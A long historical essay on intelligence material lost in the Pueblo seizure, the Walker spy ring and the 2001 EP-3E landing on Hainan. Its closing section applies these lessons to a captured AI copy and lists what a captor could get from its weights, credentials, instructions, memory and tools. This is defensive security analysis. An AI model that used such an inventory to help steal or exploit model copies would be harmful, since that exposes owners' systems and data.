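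Early on, the NSA's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo* predicted that the countries concerned might change their communications practices, replace their call signs and modify their codes. At least part of this came true. *USS Pueblo Captured*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that intelligence officials noticed that North Korea changed its communications security after the seizure in ways that would make interception harder.

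It is less clear how much of the change resulted from the captured papers. The NSA had warned in March 1969 that most countries' communications were always evolving, so attributing any one change to the *Pueblo* would be extremely difficult. North Korea also had a reason to tighten its security even without the documents, since it had just found an American ship listening off its coast. But the documents would have helped it decide what to change first.

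In Vietnam, the NSA looked for signs that the enemy knew about American missions before they began, as it should have if it was using the captured battlefield codes. The agency found none in the period it examined. This is fairly good evidence that the enemy was not exploiting those codes, whose messages were useful only briefly. It does not show whether North Vietnam used the intelligence broadcasts to improve its own security.

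Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) quotes an NSA historian who called the seizure "everyone's worst nightmare" and ranked its damage above anything the American codebreaking services had suffered before. That ranking seems justified if damage is measured by how much secret material an enemy obtained in one day. The number of signals the United States later lost because of the seizure is harder to measure, since North Korea and its allies would not have announced why they were changing a code.

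The later histories revised the forecast most sharply for American communications, which the NSA had thought were nearly safe. The State Department's account, citing Newton's *The Capture of the USS Pueblo and Its Effect on SIGINT Operations* (1992), an NSA history, dates full awareness of the losses to 1985, when investigators discovered Walker's spying. The NSA was right that the captured machines were of little use without keys, but it wrongly treated the supply of keys as secure.

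The capture also led the United States to cut back its own eavesdropping, whether or not North Korea changed its call signs. The United States suspended intelligence operations by ships of the *Pueblo*'s type, and by late 1969 it had taken the last of them out of service.

The NSA began checking which documents each remaining mobile post (aircraft, ship or ground station) carried, to remove any that the post did not need. In September 1969 a group set up by the intelligence board reviewed the rules for handling secrets in exposed places. It decided that the rules were adequate but that people had not followed them.

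## John Walker's keys and the captured American machines, 1967 to 1985

In February 1969 the Pentagon's research office asked the NSA whether the loss of the *Pueblo* would make it speed up work on new cipher equipment. Howard Barlow, the NSA's head of communications security, replied that no emergency change of hardware was needed. According to the NSA's internal history, he called this the agency's standard conclusion after such a loss, because it expected to lose tactical machines from time to time and relied on daily keys for security.

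Replacing the machines would also have been expensive. The KW-7, the most widely used of the captured machines, encrypted teleprinter traffic for the American armed forces and NATO. Crypto Museum's *KW-7* puts production at about 38,000 over twenty years and the original price at $4,500 each. Fewer existed in 1968, but users would have had to replace nearly all of them together because machines of different designs could not decrypt each other's messages. The NSA kept the KW-7 in service and issued a modified version.

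Barlow assumed that an enemy might have the machine or the key, but never both. The *Pueblo* had lost both, but the NSA had replaced the captured keys and expected to keep the new ones secret. By then a US Navy communications specialist, John Walker, had been selling keys to the Soviet Union for more than a year.

### Walker's key lists

Walker was a warrant officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia. He had invested his savings in a struggling bar. In October 1967 he photocopied a secret document at work, drove to Washington the next day and walked into the Soviet embassy. *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (historian John Prados, U.S. Naval Institute, 2010) reports that the papers Walker brought included the following month's settings for the KL-47, the oldest type of machine aboard the *Pueblo*.

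Boris Solomatin, who ran the KGB's station in the embassy, had reason to suspect a trap, because the FBI watched the building constantly. But another spy had already given the Soviets some NSA papers. Walker's list matched their markings and format, so Solomatin decided it was genuine. He talked to Walker for two hours, paid him a few thousand dollars and had him smuggled out by car.

Early in January 1968 Walker delivered a key list for the KW-7. Later that month North Korea captured two KW-7s.

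Accounts differ on when Walker started supplying keys. Crypto Museum's *USS Pueblo* gives December 1967, and others say 1968. Prados prefers October 1967 because Walker, Solomatin and Oleg Kalugin, the KGB officer who managed the case, all gave that date. All three were recalling events long afterwards, but none had an obvious reason to change the date by a few months. If they are right, Walker had been supplying keys for about three months when North Korea captured the *Pueblo*.

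The Navy protected its key lists largely by controlling and counting the paper. An inventory could reveal a missing list, but Walker photographed lists and left the originals in place. Laura Heath, a US Army major, asked in her 2005 master's thesis why the fleet broadcast, the system that carried the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea, had been defenceless against one sailor acting alone. In her abstract, which appears in Whitecaps' *Master's Thesis* (2005), she says that far too many people had access to the keys and that the Navy's audits could not, even in theory, have detected illicit copying. She also criticises the personnel checks as cursory and often late. Walker got past one of them by forging the papers to renew his own security clearance.

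Walker left the Navy in 1976 and kept spying through other people. The most useful was Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman who had begun supplying him in 1975. Walker later recruited his brother and his son. In November 1984 his former wife told the FBI about him. The agent who interviewed her noted that she had been drinking and recommended no further action, but a supervisor found the report during a routine check of inactive files. The FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985.

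Prados found no sign that American counterintelligence had known of the leak before then. The German navy had reason to suspect its ciphers in 1941, when convoys kept avoiding its U-boats. But the United States and the Soviet Union were not fighting at sea, so the US Navy had far fewer chances to notice that an opponent knew too much.

### How a machine and a key work together

The KW-7 encrypted a message by combining it with a long stream of key that its circuits generated. In the versions with a plugboard, the operator set the day's key by plugging thirty numbered cables into thirty numbered sockets in the order on his key list. When he began a message, an electronic noise source added a random element, so two messages sent on the same day used different streams.

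A captor who had only the machine would not know how to connect the cables. The first cable can go into any of thirty sockets, the second into any of the remaining twenty-nine, and so on, which gives about 2.65 × 10³² arrangements. Testing a billion of them every second would take more than eight million billion years. Codebreakers look for shortcuts instead, and knowing the circuits helps them, but the NSA had designed the machine on the assumption that an enemy might know its circuits.

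Someone who bought only the key list from a spy would know where to plug in the cables but not what the circuits behind the sockets did. Before they could use the keys, they would have to work out the machine's design from intercepted messages. The NSA thought this would have taken years for the KG-14.

Someone with both a machine and the right key could connect the cables, feed in a recording of the radio signal and let a teleprinter print the message. The random element should not have prevented this. Crypto Museum is unsure how the sending machine transmitted it, but the receiving operator did not have to enter anything. He waited a few seconds at the start of the transmission while his machine synchronised with the sender's. An eavesdropper's machine should have been able to synchronise in the same way if he had recorded the start.

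A captured machine and its key lists are much more valuable together than separately, because a working machine stays useful until its owner changes the design. Once the Soviets had a machine, each new key list Walker photographed could expose another set of messages without further codebreaking.

The NSA modified the KW-7, which might have interrupted this, since an unmodified machine probably couldn't have decrypted messages from a modified one. But the agency had to send its technicians manuals explaining the changes. Station HYPO, summarising Jack Cheevers's book *Act of War*, reports that Walker promptly sold the Soviets a copy. Their engineers could then have altered a captured machine to match.

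The *Pueblo* crew's one real success in destroying cipher equipment was smashing four sets of KL-47 rotors so thoroughly that the NSA thought it would be very difficult to reconstruct a working set. Walker could also supply the wiring of these rotors. The KGB built him an electronic device to read it, which he could use on the rotors the Navy was still issuing.

### Where the Soviets got the machines

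The evidence that the *Pueblo*'s equipment reached Soviet experts is strong but circumstantial. Prados cites the historian Mitchell Lerner, who found that within two days of the seizure North Korea sent an aircraft to Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo. The KGB then sent a team to Wonsan, the port where the North Koreans had taken the ship. American intelligence also detected a very large fax transmission to Moscow, presumably of the cipher machines' manuals. The National Security Archive, a private group that publishes declassified documents, says only that officials speculated that the plane's cargo came from the ship.

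The experts would have had plenty to examine, because the crew left two circuit boards in each of the two KW-7s when they pulled out the rest. Those boards contained the circuits that generated the key stream and combined it with the day's settings. The crew had battered the rest of the first machine, but one crewman thought the second could work again without its plug block, the removable panel holding the thirty cables. The cables ran straight from plug to plug with no secret wiring, so a competent workshop could probably have made a new block.

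The Soviets may already have had a KW-7, however. Lloyd Bucher, who had commanded the *Pueblo*, argued in a 2001 rebuttal of claims about the KW-7 and Walker that intact machines had already gone missing in Vietnam and had almost certainly reached the Soviet Union, according to Crypto Museum. Bucher had a personal interest in playing down the damage, since a Navy court of inquiry had recommended his court-martial before the Secretary of the Navy dropped the charges. But the NSA's own assessment supports part of his argument. It recorded eight KW-7s missing in Southeast Asia, though it does not show that any of them reached the Soviet Union.

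His argument does not cover the other machines. The NSA knew of no earlier compromise of the KG-14 or the KWR-37, which ships used to receive the fleet broadcasts. Walker later said that much of what he sold concerned the KL-47 and the KW-37, the broadcast system that included the KWR-37. The capture of the *Pueblo* probably helped the Soviets most with these broadcasts, because Walker was selling them the system's keys and the ship could supply the design they lacked.

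The Walker ring eventually supplied technical details as well. According to Station HYPO, Whitworth photographed manuals for both the KW-7 and the KWR-37. Station HYPO concludes that it may not matter whether the Soviets combined Walker's material with the *Pueblo*'s, since the ring alone provided both designs and keys. This is reasonable for the later years, but Whitworth began spying seven years after the ship was seized, and its machines and manuals could have been useful from the start.

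Walker claimed that the KGB had advised him not to take maintenance manuals. If so, the manuals captured on the *Pueblo* might explain why, although the KGB may simply have thought stealing more was too risky.

Soviet technicians were well placed to put one of Walker's key lists into a machine from the ship, though none of this proves that they did. In 1968 the KGB created a new codebreaking directorate, its counterpart to the NSA, and gave it charge of the Walker case, so the people receiving his keys would have been the ones most interested in an American cipher machine.

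### Whether the Soviets ordered the seizure

Kalugin went further in his memoir, *Spymaster*, suggesting that the seizure may have taken place because the Soviets wanted to study equipment described in the documents Walker had given them. The timing fits, since if Walker started in October, the KGB had about three months to ask North Korea for help, and it had a KW-7 key list shortly before the ship was captured. According to Crypto Museum, Heath concluded from the public sources that Walker's spying and the seizure were more than likely connected.

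Kalugin's position gives his suggestion some weight, but he managed Walker from Washington and would not necessarily have known what Moscow was asking of North Korea. Walker denied that his spying had contributed directly to the seizure, though he had an obvious reason to. If Bucher was right about the machines lost in Vietnam, the Soviets did not need to seize a ship to get a KW-7, but they might still have wanted the broadcast equipment.

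The KGB also sent its experts to Wonsan after the ship arrived, which suggests they had not been waiting for it. North Korea had attacked American forces before, so it did not need a Soviet request to go after a spy ship near its coast.

The Soviets seem more likely to have taken advantage of the capture than to have ordered it. Heath's conclusion might be compatible with this, depending on what sort of connection she meant.

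### What the Soviets read

The largest claims about the damage come from KGB officers. Vitaly Yurchenko, who defected to the United States, said the Soviets had deciphered more than a million American messages thanks to Walker. Solomatin boasted, "We knew everything!" He had recruited Walker and won a medal and a promotion for it, so he had reason to exaggerate. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* compares the spy ring with Britain's success against German naval ciphers and says the ring enabled the Soviet Union to decipher the US Navy's secure communications from 1967 to 1984.

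Walker's own account was much more modest. He said he had mostly supplied old key lists, which the Navy guarded less carefully, and that the KGB had never pressed him for current or future ones. He admitted giving it future KW-7 lists, but only for random dates. Prados thinks few commentators believe him. The first list he sold was for the following month, and he had a strong motive to play down his crime.

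The delivery schedule is better evidence than either side's boasts or excuses. The KGB was so worried about exposing Walker that it planned only two deliveries a year. It refused his offer of more deliveries after he retired and, from 1977, arranged to meet him once a year in Vienna. Prados infers that the Soviets could have received current or future keys for only a couple of months each year.

That estimate may be too low. The *Pueblo* carried keys for the current month and the next two. If Walker had access to a similar reserve and photographed all of it just before each delivery, two deliveries could have given the KGB up to six months' keys a year before they expired. But the KGB would still have received the other months' keys after they expired, often by several months.

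Yurchenko's figure of a million messages is consistent with gaps of this kind. Over seventeen years, it averages fewer than 60,000 messages a year. The NSA estimated that eight of the Navy's fleet broadcasts carried 65,000 messages in November 1967 alone. At that rate, the Soviets could have read a million messages with keys to those eight broadcasts for a little over fifteen months.

In a calmer interview in the 1990s, Solomatin said that Walker's information had helped the KGB understand over time how the American military thought, and he valued it most for what it showed about missile submarines. Late decryption would also have suited that use. Six-month-old messages are too old to warn anyone of an air raid, but an analyst can still learn from them how a fleet organises its patrols.

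Whether Walker's keys helped North Vietnam is therefore harder to settle. Walker had served in the war zone aboard the supply ship *Niagara Falls* and could have copied the keys in use there. Kalugin said that the North Vietnamese had benefited from Walker's material, and others claimed that Moscow had warned them of B-52 strikes and naval air operations. Solomatin, who had helped decide what to send Hanoi, denied this. He said the KGB had passed on little, and only in general terms, to protect its agent.

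Prados finds this logic inescapable. It is a good reason to doubt that Moscow regularly passed on decrypts, but Moscow could have warned of a particular raid without revealing how it knew. To get such a warning from decrypts, Moscow would have needed the keys before the raid. That could have happened in some months, but the delivery schedule makes a steady supply of warnings unlikely.

### What the damage assessment missed

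Kerckhoffs's principle holds here. None of these accounts describes the Soviets reading KW-7 messages without the keys, and the KGB's long dependence on Walker suggests that it could not do so routinely. The KGB paid him about $4,000 a month and let only a handful of officers know about the case. He also supplied war plans and other documents, so the keys were not the only reason for that effort, but they made him unusual.

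The NSA misapplied the principle when it assessed the loss of the machines. The National Security Archive calls that assessment "sanguine". The NSA did consider that keys might be stolen, but it thought a successful theft unlikely and so played down the loss.

Someone assessing the theft of a KW-7 key list could have made the opposite mistake, judging the list nearly worthless on the assumption that the Soviets had no machine to use it with. Each assessment could have been sensible on its own, but both would have been wrong because the Soviets had the machine and the keys.

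Barlow could not have allowed for a spy he did not know about, but he could have asked how useful the captured machines would be to someone who was getting keys. The answer would have been a reason to give fewer people access to key lists and to make the lists harder to copy. Heath later identified wide access and easy copying as the weaknesses.

Replacing the machines would have helped less. A new design would have made the captured ones useless, but Walker's ring could have sold the keys and manuals for it. Whitworth eventually delivered information on the newest American secure telephone system, as well as material on all four types of cipher machine the *Pueblo* had carried.

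## The EP-3 on Hainan, 2001

Thirty-three years after the capture of the *Pueblo*, China acquired similar intelligence material from an American aircraft. On 1 April 2001 a damaged US Navy EP-3E, a plane used to intercept radio and radar signals, made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days and kept the aircraft until the summer.

A joint U.S. Navy and NSA team completed a top secret damage assessment in July. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a copy in 2013, and The Intercept published it in 2017. The accompanying article, *Burn After Reading*, adds interviews with two of the crew.

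The assessors thought the landing had done little harm to American communications security (COMSEC) but significant harm to one part of American signals intelligence (SIGINT). In their view, this was because the designers of cipher equipment expected an enemy to get hold of it eventually, while the people who supplied SIGINT computers and papers assumed that crews would always protect or destroy them in time.

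### From the collision to the runway

The EP-3E had taken off from Okinawa before dawn to monitor the radio, radar and weapons signals of China's South Sea Fleet. It was in international airspace, about 70 nautical miles off Hainan, when two Chinese F-8 fighters came up behind it. The assessment gives the times in GMT, eight hours behind the time on Hainan:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01.02–01.04 | One fighter comes within ten feet, drops back, comes within five feet, drops back again and makes a third, much faster approach |
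| 01.05 | The fighter hits the EP-3E's left outboard propeller and breaks in half |
| 01.13 | The EP-3E sends a mayday call by secure satellite radio |
| 01.34 | It lands at Lingshui airfield |
| 01.41 | It reports "On deck at Lingshui" |
| About 02.00 | The mission commander orders the crew off |

The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3E rolled almost upside down and fell about 14,000 feet before Lieutenant Shane Osborn, its pilot and mission commander, fully regained control. The assessors praised his flying, but some critics thought he should have ditched in the sea or headed for Vietnam, about 180 miles away, to keep the aircraft out of Chinese hands. Osborn told The Intercept that ditching would have killed everyone. He had no flaps to slow the aircraft, his instruments were out, and he was 30,000 pounds over the normal landing weight.

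The assessors were much more critical of what happened in the cabin. The crew had 29 minutes between the collision and the landing, and about 26 more on the ground. They concluded that this was enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft. One crewman remembered having only about 20 minutes to do this before landing, because everyone had first prepared to bail out. Even so, the conclusion seems fair for the most damaging items, portable computers and papers. The crew had already packed some of the papers into satchels.

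The satchels stayed aboard because the officer in charge of the communications team thought the aircraft would ditch. The squadron's emergency plan required crews to destroy secret material before landing in hostile territory or ditching in shallow water. In water more than 6,000 feet deep, they were supposed to let the material sink with the aircraft. The communications team therefore put the satchels in a cabinet and stowed a laptop in the galley.

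Osborn had told the senior officer in the cabin that he was going to land, but that officer did not pass it on. The wind and engine noise made announcements nearly unintelligible, and the crew had swapped their headsets for tight-fitting helmets. Many realised they were landing only when they saw the coast or heard the wheels come down.

The radar team worked separately and threw more out, including two of its three laptops. The senior officer hit the laptops with the aircraft's only axe, a dull hatchet about 16 inches long, before throwing them out. Other crew members smashed the screens and controls within reach but left the tuners and signal processors intact, much as the *Pueblo*'s crew had done with their receivers. Someone used the metal box containing the cipher keys as a hammer. It sprang open, and the crew lost time gathering the keys from around the cabin.

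Only one person aboard had taken part in an airborne destruction drill, and eight had no training in it. The flight crew and the communications team also belonged to different commands and trained in different countries, so a full crew often met for the first time on its first mission.

The crew also needed their secure radio to report where they were. During the destruction they cut its power, which erased the stored frequencies, and they had already destroyed the paper copy of them. After they landed, the senior officer recalled one frequency from memory. Nobody had yet erased the radio's key, so the crew could send a last message before erasing it.

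They then tore up loose papers and scattered the pieces. Osborn left believing the destruction was complete. Several of his crew knew that much secret material was still aboard, but none told him.

### Fifteen hours for the keys, eleven days for GPS

The crew did much better at disposing of the cipher material. U.S. Navy and NSA assessors estimated that the crew had thrown about 95 per cent of the keys and codebooks into the sea, most of them in the metal box. Sixteen remained aboard, torn by hand.

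Sixteen cipher devices also remained. An appendix lists 19 items, but the assessors may not have counted three of them, a remote control unit and two readers for punched key tape. The crew had zeroized the devices, which erased the keys but left the machines intact. Zeroizing overwrites a device's memory several times with ones and zeros, and the assessors considered it completely effective.

The torn keys were less secure. They were on paper tape, and American experts managed to reassemble tape torn the way the crew described. Some of the torn pieces were missing when the aircraft came home, so China had the devices and perhaps some of the keys, the combination that made John Walker's spying so damaging. With both, it could have read any messages it had recorded from the previous day or two.

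The NSA asked the managers of the affected networks what they had sent on 31 March and 1 April. It was a weekend, and they had sent very little apart from low-level tactical reports that soon went out of date. The NSA judged that these would be of little use to China. It had not been able to run this check for the *Pueblo*'s older keys.

The EP-3E's crew also repeated one of the *Pueblo*'s mistakes by carrying too much secret material. They had nearly a month's worth of keys and codebook pages that would not come into force until well after the crew was due home. Most of this presumably went out with the box, because thirteen of the sixteen torn items were for 31 March or 1 April only. The crew could have left the paper tape in Okinawa if the flight had carried one of the squadron's electronic devices, which could hold many keys and erase them quickly.

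The United States replaced every exposed communications key within 15 hours of the landing, sending some of the new ones by radio. The German navy had taken eight weeks to change its cipher key after losing the *Magdeburg*.

The worldwide key for the Global Positioning System (GPS) took much longer to replace. Military receivers used it to check that navigation data was genuine, so China might have used it to send them false data. The key had 250,000 users, some of them in foreign forces, and nobody had ever tried to replace it everywhere at once. US Space Command, which controlled the key, finished replacing it by 12 April, eleven days after the landing, and noticed no sign of interference before then. The replacement might have taken longer if the command had not already placed the next edition of the key near its users, a practice it had learned from recent operations in Europe.

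### What "low" damage meant

The assessors used a scale based on how easily the United States could recover:

- **Low:** little or no damage, recoverable with normal effort.
- **Medium:** significant damage, recoverable with a concerted effort.
- **High:** grave damage, from which they expected no recovery.

China could therefore learn a good deal from an item that still rated low, if the United States could easily replace it or work around the loss. The COMSEC loss rated low mainly because the crew had thrown out or erased most of the keys and the NSA had replaced the rest.

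The devices themselves mattered less because other countries had already obtained the same types. Parts of one model had turned up on internet auction sites. China may still have welcomed the devices, since there was strong evidence that it had been trying to get such equipment. It did not get the maintenance manuals, because the crew did not need them and had not brought them on the flight. Manuals captured on the *Pueblo* had helped the North Koreans question the ship's technicians.

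The assessors thought China could gain most by studying how the Americans generated random keys and made their machines fail safely. If China copied these methods, the NSA would find Chinese messages harder to read, and issuing new American keys would not prevent that. The agency had had the same worry about the *Pueblo*'s alarm circuits.

### The SIGINT computers

The two most sensitive items aboard were carry-on computers. One was a rugged portable machine that processed the digital signals passing between radars, weapons and control centres. A radar station uses these signals to report what it detects to a missile battery or a fighter controller, so anyone who can interpret them gets much of the same picture almost at once. Armed forces often send this data unencrypted because it must arrive quickly and soon loses its value.

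The computer could process 40 kinds of these signals from around the world and held detailed notes on 29 of them. China was known to use only two. China could learn from the computer how the Americans read some of its own signals and how to read those of other countries. The assessors worried that China would share what it had learned with countries such as Russia, Iran and Vietnam, which might then change their signals too.

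The other computer was the laptop in the galley. It held a set of programs for identifying and analysing signals, some of them written for Chinese systems, along with tutorials, sample recordings and a manual. It also held the source code, the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a working program. China could have run the American tools with only the finished programs, but the source code made it easier to see how they worked, adapt them and add to them.

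The assessors rated the damage from each computer as medium. They did not think the programs would help China break American ciphers or find weaknesses in the protection of its own messages.

A tape recorder used with the laptop held 45 minutes of Chinese naval communications, some enciphered and some not. The tape locked inside the machine when the crew cut the power, and China returned the recorder without the tape. Jason Healey, a former signals intelligence officer, told The Intercept that a tape with both encrypted and decrypted messages might hint at how the Americans broke the cipher. But the assessment describes some of the messages as unenciphered, not decrypted, so the Chinese may have sent them in clear. In that case, the Chinese would have learned from the tape what the Americans had recorded, but not whether the Americans could break Chinese ciphers.

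### The papers, the gaps and the names

According to the U.S. Navy and NSA assessors, the most sensitive papers were instructions about which Chinese military data links to collect. These gave technical details such as frequencies, data rates and dish sizes, and revealed that the United States had information on a Chinese communications system still under development. China could respond by changing the system before it entered service, or by looking for the leak.

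Other papers showed that the Americans could pick up signals from Chinese submarines, locate the source and match it to a particular vessel. Training notes described what the Americans knew about China's submarine-launched missiles. China probably assumed that the United States knew these things about the missiles, but probably didn't realize it had learned them by listening.

A disk belonging to the radar team held a guide to what American collectors still needed to find out. It listed radar modes they understood poorly, including some they suspected foreign forces were saving for wartime. With this list, China could keep relying on the modes the Americans had not worked out and design deceptions around what they did not know.

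The main SIGINT losses, with the assessors' ratings, were:

| Item | What China could learn | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-processing computer | How the Americans read links between radars, weapons and control centres | Medium |
| Analysis laptop | How they identified and processed signals | Medium |
| Collection instructions and submarine notes | Which Chinese signals they could exploit | Medium |
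| Radar reference files and list of gaps | What they knew about radars, and what they did not | Medium |
| Lists of frequencies and call signs | Which military stations they could follow | Low |
| Built-in radio receivers | Very little, because the equipment was old and simple | Low |

The material also identified several dozen employees of the NSA and a naval intelligence station in Japan. Many of the names were in places where nobody on the flight would have looked, such as the distribution instructions of a database and the laptop's source code. Travel orders and other documents added addresses and social security numbers. The NSA's security office contacted everyone concerned and warned that some might face limits on future postings and travel.

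The crew's notes revealed secret intelligence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. The NSA planned to tell the first three about the disclosure but decided not to tell Thailand, where the signals agency had new leaders and politics were tense. The assessors expected little diplomatic damage, since American reconnaissance aircraft already landed openly in Thailand and flew from bases in Japan.

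Osborn and the assessors agree that the crew themselves gave away nothing important. Osborn later said his captors had threatened him with indefinite imprisonment unless he let them question the reconnaissance team. The assessors reported much gentler sessions, in which the Chinese mainly sought admissions of guilt for the collision and accepted even implausible answers.

### The shattered drives

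When the Americans got the two sensitive computers back, they found the hard drives shattered inside. The signal-processing computer's drive looked intact from the outside, and the laptop had no visible damage.

The assessors had a testing centre repeat what the crew remembered doing. Testers threw a machine similar to the signal-processing computer to the floor from about five feet, once and then four more times, and replaced the drive between tests. The drives were undamaged, and the assessors concluded that the Chinese had copied the originals and then destroyed them. Two special circuit boards that the computer needed to process signals were also missing.

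There is no direct evidence that China copied the drives, but it is hard to think of another good explanation for why it broke them. China had little reason to break intact drives that it had not read, and breaking them would have made it harder for the Americans to find out what it had read. The assessors reached the same conclusion about the radar team's remaining laptop, whose drive had probably survived the axe.

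The laptop from the galley also shows the risk of relying on a crew's memory. The testers dropped a similar laptop and stamped on it until it broke into pieces, presumably because someone remembered doing this to the original. But the original came back with its case unmarked. The assessors admitted that their findings could easily have been less accurate if China had not returned the computers.

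The assessment also started late, because the U.S. Navy and NSA did not form the team until 26 days after the landing. The crew's first debriefings had lasted 42 hours instead of the recommended minimum of 72, so that the crew could go home for Easter. The crew then had a month's leave, during which their memories became less accurate.

### Why the SIGINT damage was only "medium"

The assessors assumed that China would exploit everything it had found as effectively as possible. They then considered how China might respond and how long the NSA would need to recover.

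If China changed its military radar settings, the NSA expected to identify most of the radars again within a few days, although it would have to analyse each one separately. A change of call signs throughout the armed forces would be harder to deal with. China had last changed them nationwide over a two-year period in the early 1980s. The NSA had needed several months to start making sense of the new call signs, and in 2001 it still had not fully worked out the system. Another such change might take several months to a few years to solve.

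China could do more lasting harm by moving data from radio to cable, encrypting more of it, or using radios that constantly jump between frequencies. The assessors thought China was unlikely to do this everywhere because of the cost. They also expected the NSA to overcome most changes with enough work, so they rated the damage to tactical collection (listening from aircraft, ships and other mobile units) as medium. They rated the damage to all American SIGINT against China as low because the aircraft carried nothing about the satellites and secret listening posts that supplied much of the rest.

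These ratings were reasonable for the items the assessors knew about, but even their worst case covered only part of what was on board. The crew had left an incomplete inventory in Okinawa, and some secret papers were discovered only when the aircraft returned. Nobody had listed the files on the portable computers. Some of these files had come with standard software, others were left over from earlier missions, and fragments of deleted files were probably still recoverable.

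### Equipment designed to be lost

The assessors based their main argument on the difference between the two ratings. American cipher equipment still followed Kerckhoffs's principle, as it had in 1968, and the NSA had a routine for replacing keys in an emergency, so the crew's mistakes did little damage.

SIGINT had no equivalent. Its rules required crews to protect everything, and to destroy it if they no longer could. They gave no guidance on how to do this in half an hour aboard a damaged aircraft. They were also written when most secrets were in machines and on paper. By 2001 many were in software, which would survive if a crew smashed only a laptop's screen and keyboard.

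After the *Pueblo*'s capture, officials blamed people for breaking the rules. The 2001 assessors also found that crews had broken them, but they found fault with the rules themselves too, and proposed designing SIGINT equipment on the assumption that an enemy would capture it.

Replacing compromised material can't protect SIGINT as well as it protects ciphers, because the NSA had nothing to replace once China had read that the Americans were tracking its submarines. SIGINT files have to be protected before the captor reads them.

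### Carrying less and locking the rest

The assessors made 62 recommendations, the simplest of which was to carry only what a mission needed. The EP-3E was sent to listen to southern China, but it also carried notes on Russia, North Korea, India and the Persian Gulf, partly because operators brought study guides to train with on the long flights to and from their stations. An Army special forces team, whose members had to carry everything on their backs, already took far less.

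They also wanted the NSA to remove source code from software it sent into the field, since an operator can run a program without it. This would have removed some of the staff names too. They thought the laptop's tools were more powerful than the mission required and recommended a smaller set.

They recommended encrypting the information that had to travel. A captor needs the key to read an encrypted drive, which makes the drive more like a cipher machine. Encryption could also save a crew a lot of time, because erasing the drive's short key should be almost immediate, however much data the drive holds. The Air Force's RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft could already overwrite their disks on command, but this took about three hours. The Air Force hoped to get it below 30 minutes, and Osborn had landed 29 minutes after the collision.

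Encryption would have made the two computers that worried the assessors most far less useful to China. The crew would still have had to lock the drives before leaving the EP-3E, because a drive is readable while someone is using it. China could still have examined the antennas and receivers to learn what they could do.

Other, cheaper recommendations included shredders, regular drills, marks on hard drives showing where to hit them, and a bolt that would let an operator pull out the signal-processing computer's drive without a key. The assessors also wanted ground staff to keep an exact copy of every disk that went on a flight, so that the Navy would know what it had lost if an aircraft was captured.

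### Hersh's account and the later evidence

The public learned little about the damage at first. Two years later, journalists saw a censored military report that called it "highly probable" that China had obtained secret information.

Seymour Hersh described a much graver loss in *The Online Threat* (The New Yorker, 2010). He wrote that the aircraft had carried an operating system made by the NSA, with 30 to 50 million lines of code. The Navy's experts had doubted that China could work out how it functioned, according to a summary by Federal News Network. Hersh thought that mastering it would give China "a road map" for decrypting secret naval messages.

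On this account, the Navy lost its confidence in late 2008, when the NSA picked up a large number of Chinese transmissions containing intercepted American messages, some with details of planned naval movements. Admiral Timothy Keating, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, held urgent meetings and took the matter to the new Obama administration. Several current and former officials told Hersh that the Navy then replaced the operating system throughout the fleet, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The Navy did not answer his questions, according to the part of his article reproduced in *PRC island province of Hainan* (2022), a blog post.

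Hersh may be right that China was reading American messages in 2008, but the evidence linking this to the EP-3E is much weaker. The Intercept points out that he did not explain why anyone thought the aircraft was responsible. The keys aboard had been useless for new messages since April 2001, so China would have needed another source of keys, a flaw in the system or a way into the Navy's computers. Software from the aircraft might have helped China find a flaw. But the 2001 assessment does not list an NSA operating system among the losses, and Osborn remembered the equipment on the aircraft, which was two weeks away from an upgrade, as old and often broken.

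One detail in Hersh's account also looks wrong. He wrote that the crew had "zeroed out" the hard drive, but that China could still recover the data because nobody had smashed it. A commenter on security expert Schneier's blog post *Seymour Hersh on Cyberwar* (2010) asked how that was possible. The assessment suggests that the crew may simply not have wiped the drives. It records them trying to break some of the portable computers and hiding another, but it doesn't mention anyone wiping the drives of the two most sensitive ones.

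If the Navy did replace the operating system, it took the danger seriously. But it would have had good reason to do so after any suspected breach, so the replacement would not show that China had learned the system from the EP-3E. The officials Hersh spoke to disagreed about why China had revealed its success. Some of Vice-President Dick Cheney's aides saw it as a message to the incoming president, and Hersh thought it might have been a mistake.

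The assessment is a better guide to what was aboard than to what China did next. The assessors had examined the aircraft and interviewed the whole crew. By July 2001 the NSA had detected no changes in the communications of China or any other country as a result of the landing, but only three months had passed, and China had not made a major change to its communications for 15 to 20 years. The assessors thought it might take several years to judge the effects.

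Healey doubted that China had learned much new about what these aircraft collected. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence, thought the important question was whether China changed its communications later. After earlier losses, countries had sometimes abandoned the signals that the Americans were reading and sometimes changed nothing. A change by China would be hard to interpret, because it was already planning to use more fibre-optic cable and encryption, and the NSA might have lost some of the same signals even if the EP-3E had flown home.

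## What can be read out of a captured AI copy

The most damaging losses from the EP-3E were two portable computers. Someone who captured an AI system would also get a computer, and much of the data on it would be ordinary, such as passwords, documents and logs. But it would also hold the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, and neither the *Pueblo* nor the EP-3E carried anything quite like them.

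Weights are numbers, not readable text. A large language model, the kind of AI system most likely to handle secret documents, uses them to continue a piece of writing. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An AI agent connects such a model to other software so that it can search files, send messages or operate equipment. An AI copy is one running instance, with its weights, instructions, memory, files and credentials.

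### An inventory of the loss

After a capture, the owner would have at least five things to consider:

| Part of the copy | What a captor could do with it | What the owner could change |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials: passwords, access tokens, private keys | Enter other systems under the copy's name | Cancel and reissue them, often within hours |
| Instructions | Learn the copy's task and limits | Rewrite them for other copies, often within hours |
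| Memory and files | Read past conversations, documents and plans | Change the plans, but not recover the text |
| Connected tools | See which databases and equipment the copy could reach, and use any still open | Cut the connections, often within hours |
| Weights | Run the model, question it and search it for training material | Train a new model |

Credentials resemble cipher keys, and how long they take to replace depends largely on how many users share them, as the United States found with the GPS key in 2001. An owner who gave each AI copy its own credentials could cancel one copy's access without disturbing the others.

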